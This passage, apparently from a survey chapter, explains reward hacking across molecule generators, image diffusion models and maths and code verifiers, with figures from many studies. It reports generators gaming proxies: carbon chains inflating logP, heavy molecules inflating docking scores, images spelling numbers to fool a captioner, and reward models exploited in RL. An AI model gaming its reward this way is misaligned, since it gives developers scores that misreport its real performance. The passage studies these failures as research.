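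The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Even someone who knew the exact quality of each answer could only pick the best relevant one, and the quality of the best rises slowly as the number of answers grows. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the square root of log M by only 41%.

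This argument assumes that answers are unrelated, so knowing that one polite, accurate answer is good doesn't help predict whether the next one is. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, so the limit might not apply to them. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula on real networks. They took gold scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score.

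The peaks closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

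These figures are optimistic in one respect, since the researchers could see the gold score and stop exactly at the peak. They also used best-of-N and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning instead of training language models against the proxies.

Collecting new comparisons during training may help more than enlarging a fixed dataset, because people then judge the outputs that the current reward model gets wrong. Stiennon and colleagues did this by adding summaries from their latest models to later batches. The 2026 formula does not cover this approach, because it assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b · d · log k to the final gold score. They assumed that a and b stay the same from round to round, and did not test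 the prediction.

Both calculations assume that the source of the labels is correct. More comparisons would help a reward model predict which answers people choose, but if people choose flattering answers, the model would also reward flattery more reliably.

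## Molecules: property scores as a reward

Drug design has a firmer test of quality than music or summaries do, because a laboratory can make a molecule and measure its effects. But laboratory work is slow and expensive, and there are too many candidates to test. Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, cite a common estimate of more than 10^60 possible drug-like molecules. Programs that design molecules therefore rely on scores a computer can calculate quickly. Some of these scores are formulas chemists wrote to sort existing compounds, and others come from models fitted to laboratory measurements.

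### Molecules written as text

A network can write molecules much as it writes melodies, because a notation called SMILES represents a molecule as a line of characters. Each letter (or pair of letters, such as Cl for chlorine) stands for an atom, and software fills in the hydrogens. CCO is ethanol, with two carbons and an oxygen in a row. Parentheses enclose a side branch, and a repeated digit marks two atoms that bond to close a ring. Amphetamine is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1, where the six lower-case carbons form a benzene ring.

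A single wrong character can make a string meaningless. For example, C1CC opens a ring and never closes it. Chemistry software counts a string as valid if it can turn the string into a molecule that obeys basic bonding rules. A valid string can still describe a useless or unstable molecule.

### What the usual scores measure

| Score | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| logP | How much better the molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water | Any effect on a disease |
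| QED (drug-likeness) | How closely its size, greasiness and other simple properties match those of known drugs, from 0 to 1 | Whether it acts on the intended protein, its safety, how to make it |
| SA (synthetic accessibility) | How hard it is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10, judged by how common its fragments are and how complex it looks | An actual recipe, the ingredients, the yield, the cost |
| Docking | How tightly it binds to a protein, judged by fitting it into a computer model of the binding site | Much of the protein's movement, effects on other proteins, what the body does to the drug |

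LogP is logarithmic, so each extra point means a tenfold higher ratio of the molecule's concentration in octanol to its concentration in water. A higher logP is not always better, because a drug has to travel in blood, which is mostly water, and also cross oily cell membranes. Under Lipinski's rule of five, a rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth, poor absorption is more likely when logP is above 5 or the molecular weight is above 500.

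Liu and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, describe QED, SA and docking scores as proxies that stop measuring what they are meant to measure when strongly optimised. They also found that papers on molecule generators often offer only simple measures such as QED and SA as chemical evidence.

### Patching the reward in Sequence Tutor

After their melody experiment, Jaques and colleagues used the same method to generate drug-like molecules. They first trained a network to imitate SMILES strings, but only about a third of its strings were valid. They then used RDKit, an open-source chemistry library, to write a reward for validity, high logP, easy synthesis and high QED. They also borrowed a penalty from earlier work for carbon rings with more than six atoms.

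The model scored well with two kinds of worthless output. It repeatedly wrote the string N, which is ammonia, and it wrote long chains of carbon atoms (CCCCC and so on) with an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues then added two more penalties, one for strings shorter than any in the training data and one for more carbons in a row than any training string contained.

Both penalties apply only to strings more extreme than every training example. A chain as long as the longest one in the data is not penalized, however rare such chains are. The reference model also did little to prevent long chains, because carbon is so common in the training data that the model gives it a high probability.

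The researchers also raised the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.95. Software can check whether a string is valid only once the string is complete, and with a factor of 0.95, a reward that arrives 40 characters later still counts for 13% of its value.

They generated 100,000 strings with each model:

| Measure | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Average logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
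| Average QED | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Average penalty for difficult synthesis | 2.77 | 1.79 |
| Average penalty for large rings | 0.096 | 0.001 |

QED fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explain that the model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbons, which are easy to make, have a high logP and are more likely to be valid. The gains on those scores evidently outweighed the loss on QED.

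The rise in logP is a doubtful improvement too. A molecule at the old average dissolves about 120 times better in octanol than in water, and one at the new average about 16,000 times better, which is not far below Lipinski's limit. The paper reports no chemist's opinion of the molecules, so this experiment has no equivalent of the listening study that supported the melody results. To raise the low QED, the paper suggests increasing the reward for QED and adding more chemical knowledge, which would be further patches to the reward function.

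Later work suggests that building validity into the model or the notation works better than rewarding it. In *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold*, Brossard, Frigo and Dehaene (2021) tested another recurrent network that wrote SMILES. After training by imitation alone, 87% of its strings were valid. Their own model builds a molecule atom by atom and gives zero probability to any bond that would exceed an atom's limit, and 97% of its molecules were valid. In SELFIES, a newer notation, every correctly formed string describes a valid molecule.

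### Long carbon chains on the logP benchmark

A popular benchmark for molecule generators uses nearly the same reward, penalised logP, which is logP minus penalties for difficult synthesis and oversized rings. The task is to find molecules with the highest possible score, and a very long carbon chain scores extremely well.

Brossard and colleagues compared the three top-scoring molecules from each of several programs with ZINC, a database of drug-like molecules on which they trained their own models. To estimate how realistic these molecules were, they fitted bell curves to the properties of the molecules in ZINC, leaving out logP. They calculated the log-likelihood of each program's top-scoring molecules, which is higher for molecules that resemble those in the database. They repeated the calculation with features from ChemNet, a neural network for chemistry.

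| Source of molecules | Best penalised logP | Log-likelihood, simple properties | Log-likelihood, ChemNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC database | 4.52 | −37 | 291 |
| JT-VAE | 5.30 | −38 | 283 |
| GCPN | 7.98 | −101 | −226 |
| SMILES network | 11.87 | −164 | −171 |
| GraphAF | 12.23 | −286 | 130 |
| All SMILES | 12.34 | −210 | −333 |
| LRS (basic version) | 5.42 | −36 | 427 |
| LRS (highest-scoring version) | 6.98 | −51 | 293 |

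The programs with scores near 12 mostly repeated one pattern many times. GraphAF generated molecules with up to 40 rotatable bonds, which make a molecule floppy, while no molecule in the database had more than ten. GraphAF and GCPN both use reinforcement learning. To keep their output realistic, GraphAF starts from a pretrained model and GCPN has a discriminator, like the one in GAPT, but neither safeguard was enough here.

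Which programs did worst depends on which of the two realism measures is used, so the exact numbers matter less than the large gap between the highest scorers and the database. On this benchmark, a score far above anything in the database is better evidence of a flaw in the reward than of a good design.

LRS, or learned realism sampling, is the method that Brossard and colleagues proposed. It never trains a network on the score. Instead, it repeats these steps:

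1. Remove the last few atoms from the current molecule.
2. Let a network trained only to imitate the database grow the missing part again.
3. Keep the new molecule if its score is higher. If its score is lower, keep it with probability e^((new score − old score)/T).

T is a temperature that the program lowers as it runs. At the starting value of 0.1, the program accepts a 0.1-point drop in score 37% of the time, which helps it escape local optima.

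LRS gave up the highest scores, but it did well on a more realistic task, in which each program had to improve 800 low-scoring molecules without changing them too much. The task measured change by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. With a minimum similarity of 0.4, the best version of LRS raised the score by an average of 4.44, compared with 3.72 for GraphAF. Staying close to real molecules therefore did not prevent large gains, though the score was still penalised logP.

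### High scores for molecules nobody can make

Even a sensible-looking molecule is useless if chemists cannot make it. To measure how common this problem was, Gao and Coley first tested existing databases with ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule to chemicals a laboratory can buy. It found a synthesis route for 89.8% of a sample from MOSES, a collection of small, drug-like molecules, and 68.3% of a sample from ChEMBL, which contains many compounds that chemists have already made. It found routes for only 3.5% of a sample from GDB-17, an exhaustive computer-generated list of possible structures.

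The ChEMBL figure suggests that ASKCOS misses some routes, although the database also includes natural products that chemists extracted rather than synthesized. ASKCOS is therefore also a proxy, but it is more detailed than the SA score because it proposes a route that a chemist can check.

Models trained only to imitate a database produced molecules about as easy to make as those in the database, but optimisation produced molecules that were harder to make. Gao and Coley ran three algorithms on a set of hand-written objectives that each combined several properties, and examined the top 100 molecules from each run. With ChEMBL as the starting data, ASKCOS found synthesis routes for 30.2% of the top molecules on the harder objectives. In some runs it found none, so filtering the results would have left nothing to test.

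Multiplying each objective by a rescaled SA score raised the share to 80.2%. Using SCScore, a learned measure of complexity, raised it only to 55.4%. SCScore had also been worse than the SA score, and even than the length of the SMILES string, at predicting which database molecules had routes.

Adding the SA score lowered the best result on the original objective, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for some tasks. Part of that drop was not a real loss, because it came from giving up molecules with no known synthesis route. In some cases, the best molecule for which ASKCOS could find a route scored higher on the original objective when the SA score was included.

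### Docking favours large, greasy molecules

Docking scores concern a particular protein, so they seem closer to the real goal than logP. They can still reward size, because a larger molecule can touch the protein in more places. Liu and Liu report that scores from Vina, a widely used docking program, rise strongly with molecular size, and that a generator can inflate them just by adding atoms.

In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) deliberately used docking as the only reward for their generator, Saturn, which designed molecules to bind to ClpP, an enzyme found in bacteria and humans. After 10,000 docking calculations, Saturn's best scores roughly matched those that other programs had reached with up to 400,000. Its best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, with low QED, and the researchers dismissed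 them as not meaningful. They ran this experiment only once, but the best molecules from three of the four other programs also had average QED scores of 0.32 or less.

They then added a synthesis-planning program, AiZynthFinder, to the reward. With ChEMBL as training data and 1,000 calculations per run, Saturn found an average of 49 distinct molecules with good docking scores. AiZynthFinder found a synthesis route for 84% of them, but their average QED was still only 0.36. When the reward also included QED and the SA score, average QED rose to 0.70 and average molecular weight fell from 442 to 368, but the number of distinct molecules fell to four.

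Guo and Schwaller conclude that designers should put every property they care about into the reward. Their results support this for properties that a program can calculate, but each added property makes good molecules harder to find. Designers would also have to know in advance which properties to add.

*In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports another case involving carbon chains, in which the generator REINVENT 4 had a different docking program as its only reward. The generator's best molecules shared the same core and had long, flexible tails that touched another part of the protein. The tails raised the docking score but made the molecules harder to make and less likely to behave well in the body.

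They propose dividing the docking score by the number of atoms or capping it, and penalising flexibility, size and long chains. They warn that such constraints can also exclude useful molecules.

### Keeping designs where predictions are reliable

Properties such as how quickly the liver breaks down a drug have no simple formula, so researchers train a model on laboratory measurements to predict them. The predictor is a learned reward, and it is usually accurate only for molecules similar to those in its training data, a range chemists call its applicability domain. A generator that searches for high predictions can easily leave this domain, because some of the highest predictions will be errors on unfamiliar molecules.

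A KL penalty does not directly solve this problem, because the generator may start from a model trained on a much larger and more varied dataset than the predictor's.

In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) present DyRAMO, a method that includes the predictor's range in the reward. They used it to design drugs that block EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs target. Three predictors estimated how strongly a molecule blocks EGFR, how well it resists breakdown in the body, and how easily it passes through membranes.

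Each predictor has a reliability level ρ between 0.1 and 0.9. A molecule is within range if its Tanimoto similarity to at least one molecule in that predictor's training data reaches ρ. A higher ρ means safer predictions but leaves fewer molecules to choose from. The three ranges may not overlap at all if every ρ is high, and nobody can tell in advance which settings will work. DyRAMO therefore searches for them in a loop:

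1. Choose a level ρ for each of the three predictors.
2. Run the generator. A molecule outside any of the three ranges gets a reward of zero. For the rest, the program converts each prediction to a desirability between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted geometric mean of the three.
3. Score the whole run by multiplying a measure of how high the levels were by the average reward of the top 10% of molecules. Use the result to choose the next three levels.

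The geometric mean makes it harder for a high score on one property to make up for a very low score on another. With equal weights, desirabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.42, compared with 0.6 for their ordinary average.

Testing each of the 512,000 combinations of levels requires a full run of the generator. DyRAMO tried ten at random, then chose 30 more using Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising settings from the results so far. The best run scored about 0.38, while no run in a purely random search scored above about 0.2.

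The final levels were 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for resisting breakdown and 0.43 for passing through membranes. The resulting molecules had high predicted activity, and many contained quinazoline, a structure typical of known EGFR drugs. Without the limits, the generator's molecules also had high predicted activity but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that requires similarity to known molecules will produce familiar ones. Yoshizawa and colleagues ran two more demanding tests. In one, they removed the approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and DyRAMO still produced one of them, gefitinib, although the generator was trained on ChEMBL, which may have included it. In the other, they removed 777 molecules that linked the three datasets, and DyRAMO rediscovered several that earlier laboratory work had shown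 to block EGFR strongly.

These results show that real drugs can fall within the limits. They don't show how often a new design would work, since the researchers did not make or test any. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability because of activity cliffs, where a tiny change in structure causes a large change in effect. A predictor can therefore be badly wrong about a molecule very similar to one in its training data. When the team increased the number of properties from three to 13, most of the reliability levels had to be low.

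### Learning from chemists' judgements

An experienced chemist can often see problems that no formula includes. The Focused Synthesizability score (FSscore) uses this experience to estimate how easy a molecule is to make. Guo and Schwaller describe it as drawing on expert preferences, whereas the SA score depends on how often fragments appear in databases. This is the same idea as learning a reward for summaries from human comparisons.

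Van den Broek and colleagues propose doing this for the whole design, not only for synthesis. Each week, a panel of chemists would compare pairs of molecules on ease of synthesis, likely risks in the body, novelty and chances in the clinic. A small reward model would learn from these choices, and the generator would train on it with a KL penalty. Fixed rules would always restrict dangerous structures, limit basic properties and keep molecules within the range where the predictors are reliable.

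The proposal includes no experimental results, and a weekly panel would supply far fewer comparisons than the tens of thousands used for summaries. But the panel would let the reward change as a project's needs change. Its frequent reviews could also catch a problem like the flexible tails within a week, before a laboratory spent money on the molecules.

### Results from the laboratory

Liu and Liu found that most papers on new molecule generators evaluate the molecules only with computed scores. If docking was the reward, a good final docking score is also weak evidence of success, just as a translation metric is a poor test of a system trained on it. Liu and Liu recommend checking the molecules with methods that were not used in the reward.

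Some generated molecules have been made and tested. A 2019 project used a generator called GENTRL, with reinforcement learning, to design molecules that block the protein DDR1. According to Gao and Coley, the team filtered 30,000 generated structures down to 40 and selected six, based on how easy they would be to make. Liu and Liu report that two worked in tests on cells and that one behaved well in mice. An AI-assisted programme produced rentosertib, a treatment for tissue scarring, which has reached a published Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients.

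Both came from the same industrial group, and neither isolates the effect of the reward. The DDR1 result depended on heavy filtering after generation as well as on the score that guided the generator.

Reviewers assess these successes differently. Guo and Schwaller wrote in 2024 that laboratory validation had surged and that many candidates were moving into clinical trials. A year later, van den Broek and colleagues judged that generative AI had "yet to demonstrate clear and consistent value" in real drug projects. The two views are compatible, because a growing number of candidates does not show that generators find better drugs, or find them faster, than chemists using older methods.

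## Images: file size, object counts and taste scores as rewards

Reward hacking is easier to see in images than in molecules, because anyone can see what the training has done to a picture. Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds noise to real images and a network learns to remove a little of it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network perhaps 50 times, getting a slightly cleaner picture each time.

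Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each of these steps as an action, much as a language model's choice of a token is an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action is the next, cleaner picture, which the program draws from a bell curve around the network's prediction. The reward r comes only at the end, for the finished image x₀. Training moves the network's weights in the direction

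average of Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x₀, c)

where c is the prompt, x_t is the picture with t steps to go, and the sum runs over all the steps. This makes every step of a run more likely if the run ended in a high-scoring image. The probability of a whole image is practically impossible to calculate, but the probability of one step is easy.

### File size, beauty and a match with the prompt

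The first reward was a pure formula based on file size. Black and colleagues fixed the images at 512 × 512 pixels, compressed them as JPEGs and measured the resulting files. They chose file size because captions rarely mention it, so no prompt can ask for it. The model removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals it was drawing when it was rewarded for small files. When the reward favored large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise, which JPEG compresses badly. With more training the animals disappeared and only noise remained. The formula measured file size accurately, but it didn't measure whether the image still showed an animal, which the researchers also wanted.

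The second reward was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a simple model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks, and training turned naturalistic images of animals into artistic drawings. This would not be an improvement for a user who wanted a photograph.

The third reward measured how well the image matched the prompt. LLaVA, a model that writes text about images, described each picture, and a program scored how close the description was in meaning to the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as riding a bike. Training made the pictures match their prompts much better. The untrained model never produced a dolphin riding a bike, so that prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from. It improved on that prompt only through training on the others. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like. Black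 and colleagues suggest that such scenes appear more often as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA describes simple cartoons more reliably.

When asked for a given number of animals, the model learned to roughly spell the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". This could earn reward because writing in a picture can change LLaVA's description of it.

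The researchers used no KL penalty. They looked for the last saved version of each model before its images deteriorated, and left overoptimisation to later work. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping avoids the collapse without addressing its cause. Images can also become less varied before they visibly deteriorate. In *Towards Better Alignment* (2025), the same training method with another prompt-matching reward lowered a standard diversity score on all three kinds of prompt tested.

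### Counting with an object detector

An object detector is harder to fool with writing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used the checker from GenEval, a benchmark of prompts that specify objects, numbers, colours and positions. The checker locates the objects in an image, and the reward for counting is

r = 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

If a prompt asks for six turtles, an image with eight would earn 0.67, and words above the turtles should not raise the score. When a prompt specifies position or colour, the model earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the position or colour is also right. For signs and posters, a separate rule counts how many characters would have to change to turn the text in the image into the requested text.

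Their model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, normally follows a fixed path from the initial noise to the image, which leaves reinforcement learning little to explore. So the researchers added randomness at each step, with a correction that keeps the overall range of images the same. They scored each image relative to others generated from the same prompt.

The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. The counting score rose from 50% to 95% and the position score from 24% to 99%. Accuracy in rendering text rose from 59% to 92%.

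The same checker supplied the reward and produced the GenEval figures, so those figures alone could reflect its quirks. Other tests suggest much of the gain is real. A version trained on two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for spatial position rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for texture fell slightly.

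The GenEval checker also makes mistakes. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a different way of controlling image generators, had GPT-5.5 review 227 of its images that the checker had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. Those judgments came from another model, and the audit covered only one system's failures, so it does not show how often the checker passes bad images. It does suggest that by 2026 many of the remaining errors on GenEval were the checker's own, and that a model trained to remove them would be learning to satisfy the detector.

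### What the counting reward cost

Without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it also reached 95% and quality fell only to 4.01, although training took longer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that a KL penalty on language models only had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did more than that for Flow-GRPO, since stopping early would have lowered the GenEval score.

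PickScore is a reward model trained on human comparisons of images. When it was used as the reward without the penalty, image quality held up, but variety fell so far that different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off on the same image model, training each version for 2,000 steps. HPSv3 is another reward model trained on human preferences.

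| Training on the GenEval reward | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

An ordinary penalty protected the images but slowed learning. It can also make it harder for a model to learn things the reference model cannot do. After training on one to nine objects, the unpenalised model drew ten objects correctly 28% of the time, compared with 9% for a version with a fairly strong penalty and 1% for the untrained model.

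GARDO makes three changes:

- It applies the penalty only to suspicious images, about 10% of them. An image is suspicious if it ranks much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models.
- It replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model from time to time, so that the penalty does not hold the model to its original abilities.
- It increases the credit for a good image that looks unlike the others for the same prompt.

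GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time. Its variety score is less impressive because training rewarded a similar measure. Its HPSv3 score stayed slightly below the untrained model's.

In a study by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), *The Image as Its Own Reward*, 12 expert evaluators compared pairs of images. The evaluators also rated a model trained by Flow-GRPO on the text rule below the untrained model for both aesthetics and quality. The trained model seems to have had no KL penalty, since the paper tests a penalised version separately. The penalised version reached only 0.80 on text accuracy, compared with 0.91 for the first model.

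### Distorted images with high scores

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on one model, Janus-Pro, which builds images from tokens instead of by removing noise. Training on HPS, an earlier version of HPSv3, produced bright, oversaturated pictures. Training on an object detector, or on a model that judged whether the image matched the prompt, produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward, including HPS and the detector together, also left structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

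To find out why, the researchers made 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such faults. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely above chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it checks whether an object such as a racket is present, not whether it is bent. The LAION-type aesthetic score was higher for the clean image in only 42% of pairs.

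Their remedy, ArtifactReward, needs about 200 example images. A program uses the examples to refine a written question about visible faults, and the reward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no". ArtifactReward chose the clean image in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to the detector reward raised realism from 0.41 to 0.56 on a separate benchmark.

The untrained model scored only 0.36 for realism on that benchmark, lower than it scored after training on any of the rewards, which also complicates the paper's account. Either training helped more than the worst examples suggest, or the benchmark's measure of realism misses some of the same faults.

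### GAN-RM: a few hundred target images

GAN-RM avoids both written rules and human comparisons. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, argue that lists of quality dimensions are incomplete and hard to weigh against each other, while preference models need hundreds of thousands of labels or more. They ask the user only for a few hundred examples of good images. The method is a discriminator used as a reward, as in GAPT for music, and each round works as follows:

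1. The image model generates as many pictures as there are target images.
2. A small network, built on a frozen image-recognition model called CLIP, learns to tell the two sets apart.
3. It scores further pictures from the model. The highest-scoring ones join the training data as partial positives and lower-scoring ones as negatives, and the network trains again.
4. The image model generates ten pictures for each prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the first.

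The next round starts with the improved image model and a new discriminator.

The researchers used 500 target images from the JourneyDB dataset. They compared GAN-RM with DiffusionDPO, which learns from a million human-labelled examples. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a real or target set, so lower is better. The other columns show two preference scores and a measure of how well the images match the prompt.

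| Model | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 | 0.698 |
| with DiffusionDPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 | 0.709 |
| with GAN-RM, one round | 66.20 | 0.099 | 19.631 | 0.693 |
| with GAN-RM, three rounds | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.710 |
| SDXL | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 | 0.744 |
| with DiffusionDPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 | 0.765 |
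| with GAN-RM | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 | 0.753 |

The paper claims that GAN-RM performs comparably to DiffusionDPO or better. This holds for the older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only after more than one round. On SDXL, a stronger model, GAN-RM improved on the starting point but scored worse than DiffusionDPO on every metric except FID. The researchers calculated FID against JourneyDB, the source of the target images, which favours GAN-RM. PickScore favours DiffusionDPO because both were trained on the same preference dataset.

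In a user study, 14 volunteers preferred GAN-RM's images to those of the base Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 74.4% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the additional training helped. The study does not show whether 500 images can replace a million labels, because the volunteers did not see DiffusionDPO's images.

The discriminator's formula also leaves out the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong animal can score as well as one of the right animal. After the first round, the images matched the prompt slightly less well than before training. Increasing the number of target images from 50 to 500 made surprisingly little difference, lowering the FID from 66.98 to 66.13. Fifty pictures contain little information about composition or anatomy, so the network may have learned mainly the general look of the collection.

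A video experiment compares GAN-RM more directly with engineered quality dimensions. With 500 target clips, GAN-RM raised a broad quality score from 80.44 to 81.38, while VideoDPO, whose reward combines many specialised vision models, reached 81.93. GAN-RM achieved almost two thirds of VideoDPO's gain with far less design work.

To discourage unsafe pictures, the researchers used 15,690 safe images rather than a few hundred. The measured rate of inappropriate output from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 42 to 18, but CLIPScore also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a safe picture should not match an unsafe prompt.

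GAN-RM's tests did not include counting, but Mao and colleagues tried a similar reward on GenEval. Their discriminator learned from reference images made by another generator, Qwen-Image, and 200 of these worked about as well as 1,000. Evaluators preferred the trained model's images to the untrained model's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, but the GenEval score rose only from 0.61 to 0.69, far short of the 0.95 that Flow-GRPO reached with rules for counting, colour and position.

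For written text, combining the rule with a second reward for similarity to a reference image gave a text accuracy of 0.91, the same as with the rule alone. Evaluators preferred the look of the new images in 85.3% of comparisons.

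## Mathematics and code: answer checkers and tests as a reward

Mathematics and code are the strongest modern case for hand-written rewards because their outputs are easier to check than pictures. Counting the turtles in a picture takes an object detector, which can make mistakes. If the right answer to a maths problem is 42, a few lines of code can check whether the model's answer is 42. Software can also run a program that a model has written and test whether it returns the right results.

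Researchers call the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, checks each answer and usually gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, a rule-based verifier gives the same answer the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run. Developers can also read the rule and work out what it encourages, which is much harder with a learned reward. The guide recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, but notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

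### Comparing answers within a group

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens according to its advantage, with the usual KL penalty. A limit called clipping stops one round of updates from changing any token's probability too much.

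If the model writes 16 answers and four are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer has −0.26, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect.

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

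An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that this prediction is difficult when a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The second network is also usually about as large as the model, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by omitting it.

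### DeepSeek-R1's rules

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without human-written worked solutions. The reward used rules for accuracy and format, weighted equally. DeepSeek added a language rule for R1, the version it built for users.

- **Accuracy:** the final answer has to match the reference answer, or the program has to pass a set of tests. The model puts a maths answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the verifier can find it.
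- **Format:** the reasoning has to appear between two markers, separate from the answer.
- **Language consistency:** the model earns more when a larger share of the words in its reasoning is in the target language.

Although none of these rules describes good reasoning, R1-Zero began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Over 10,400 training steps, with 16 answers per question, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers.

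These results were striking in January 2025, but the model may have seen some of the problems in training, because the contest took place before the base model's data cutoff. DeepSeek removed matching text from the training data but acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases. A Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff provides better evidence. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, scored 43.2%.

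R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and the accuracy rule did not penalize this as long as the answer was right. The language rule fixed the problem. When DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model, the reasoning stayed in one language, maths performance was about the same, and coding got slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the drop in coding performance because people found the output easier to read.

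DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have required a lot of computation and complicated training.

But rule-based rewards alone did not produce a good assistant. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5. DeepSeek therefore also trained R1 on learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. It set this limit because it had found that the helpfulness reward could keep rising while the model got worse at programming contests. R1 scored 92.3 on ArenaHard.

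### Correct answers marked wrong

A verifier that compares text will reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". Most maths verifiers include rules for such cases, but no list of rules covers every way to write an answer. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a verifier that rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because the model had put the whole equation in a box.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three popular rule-based verifiers reject correct answers. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, after confirming that its labels closely matched people's. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. The figure reached 22% on a difficult maths dataset and more than 40% on general science questions. The verifiers rejected more correct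 answers from stronger models, because those models could solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated.

Small differences in a verifier's settings also affect how many answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which the auditors rewrote answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested four verifier configurations on them. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers.

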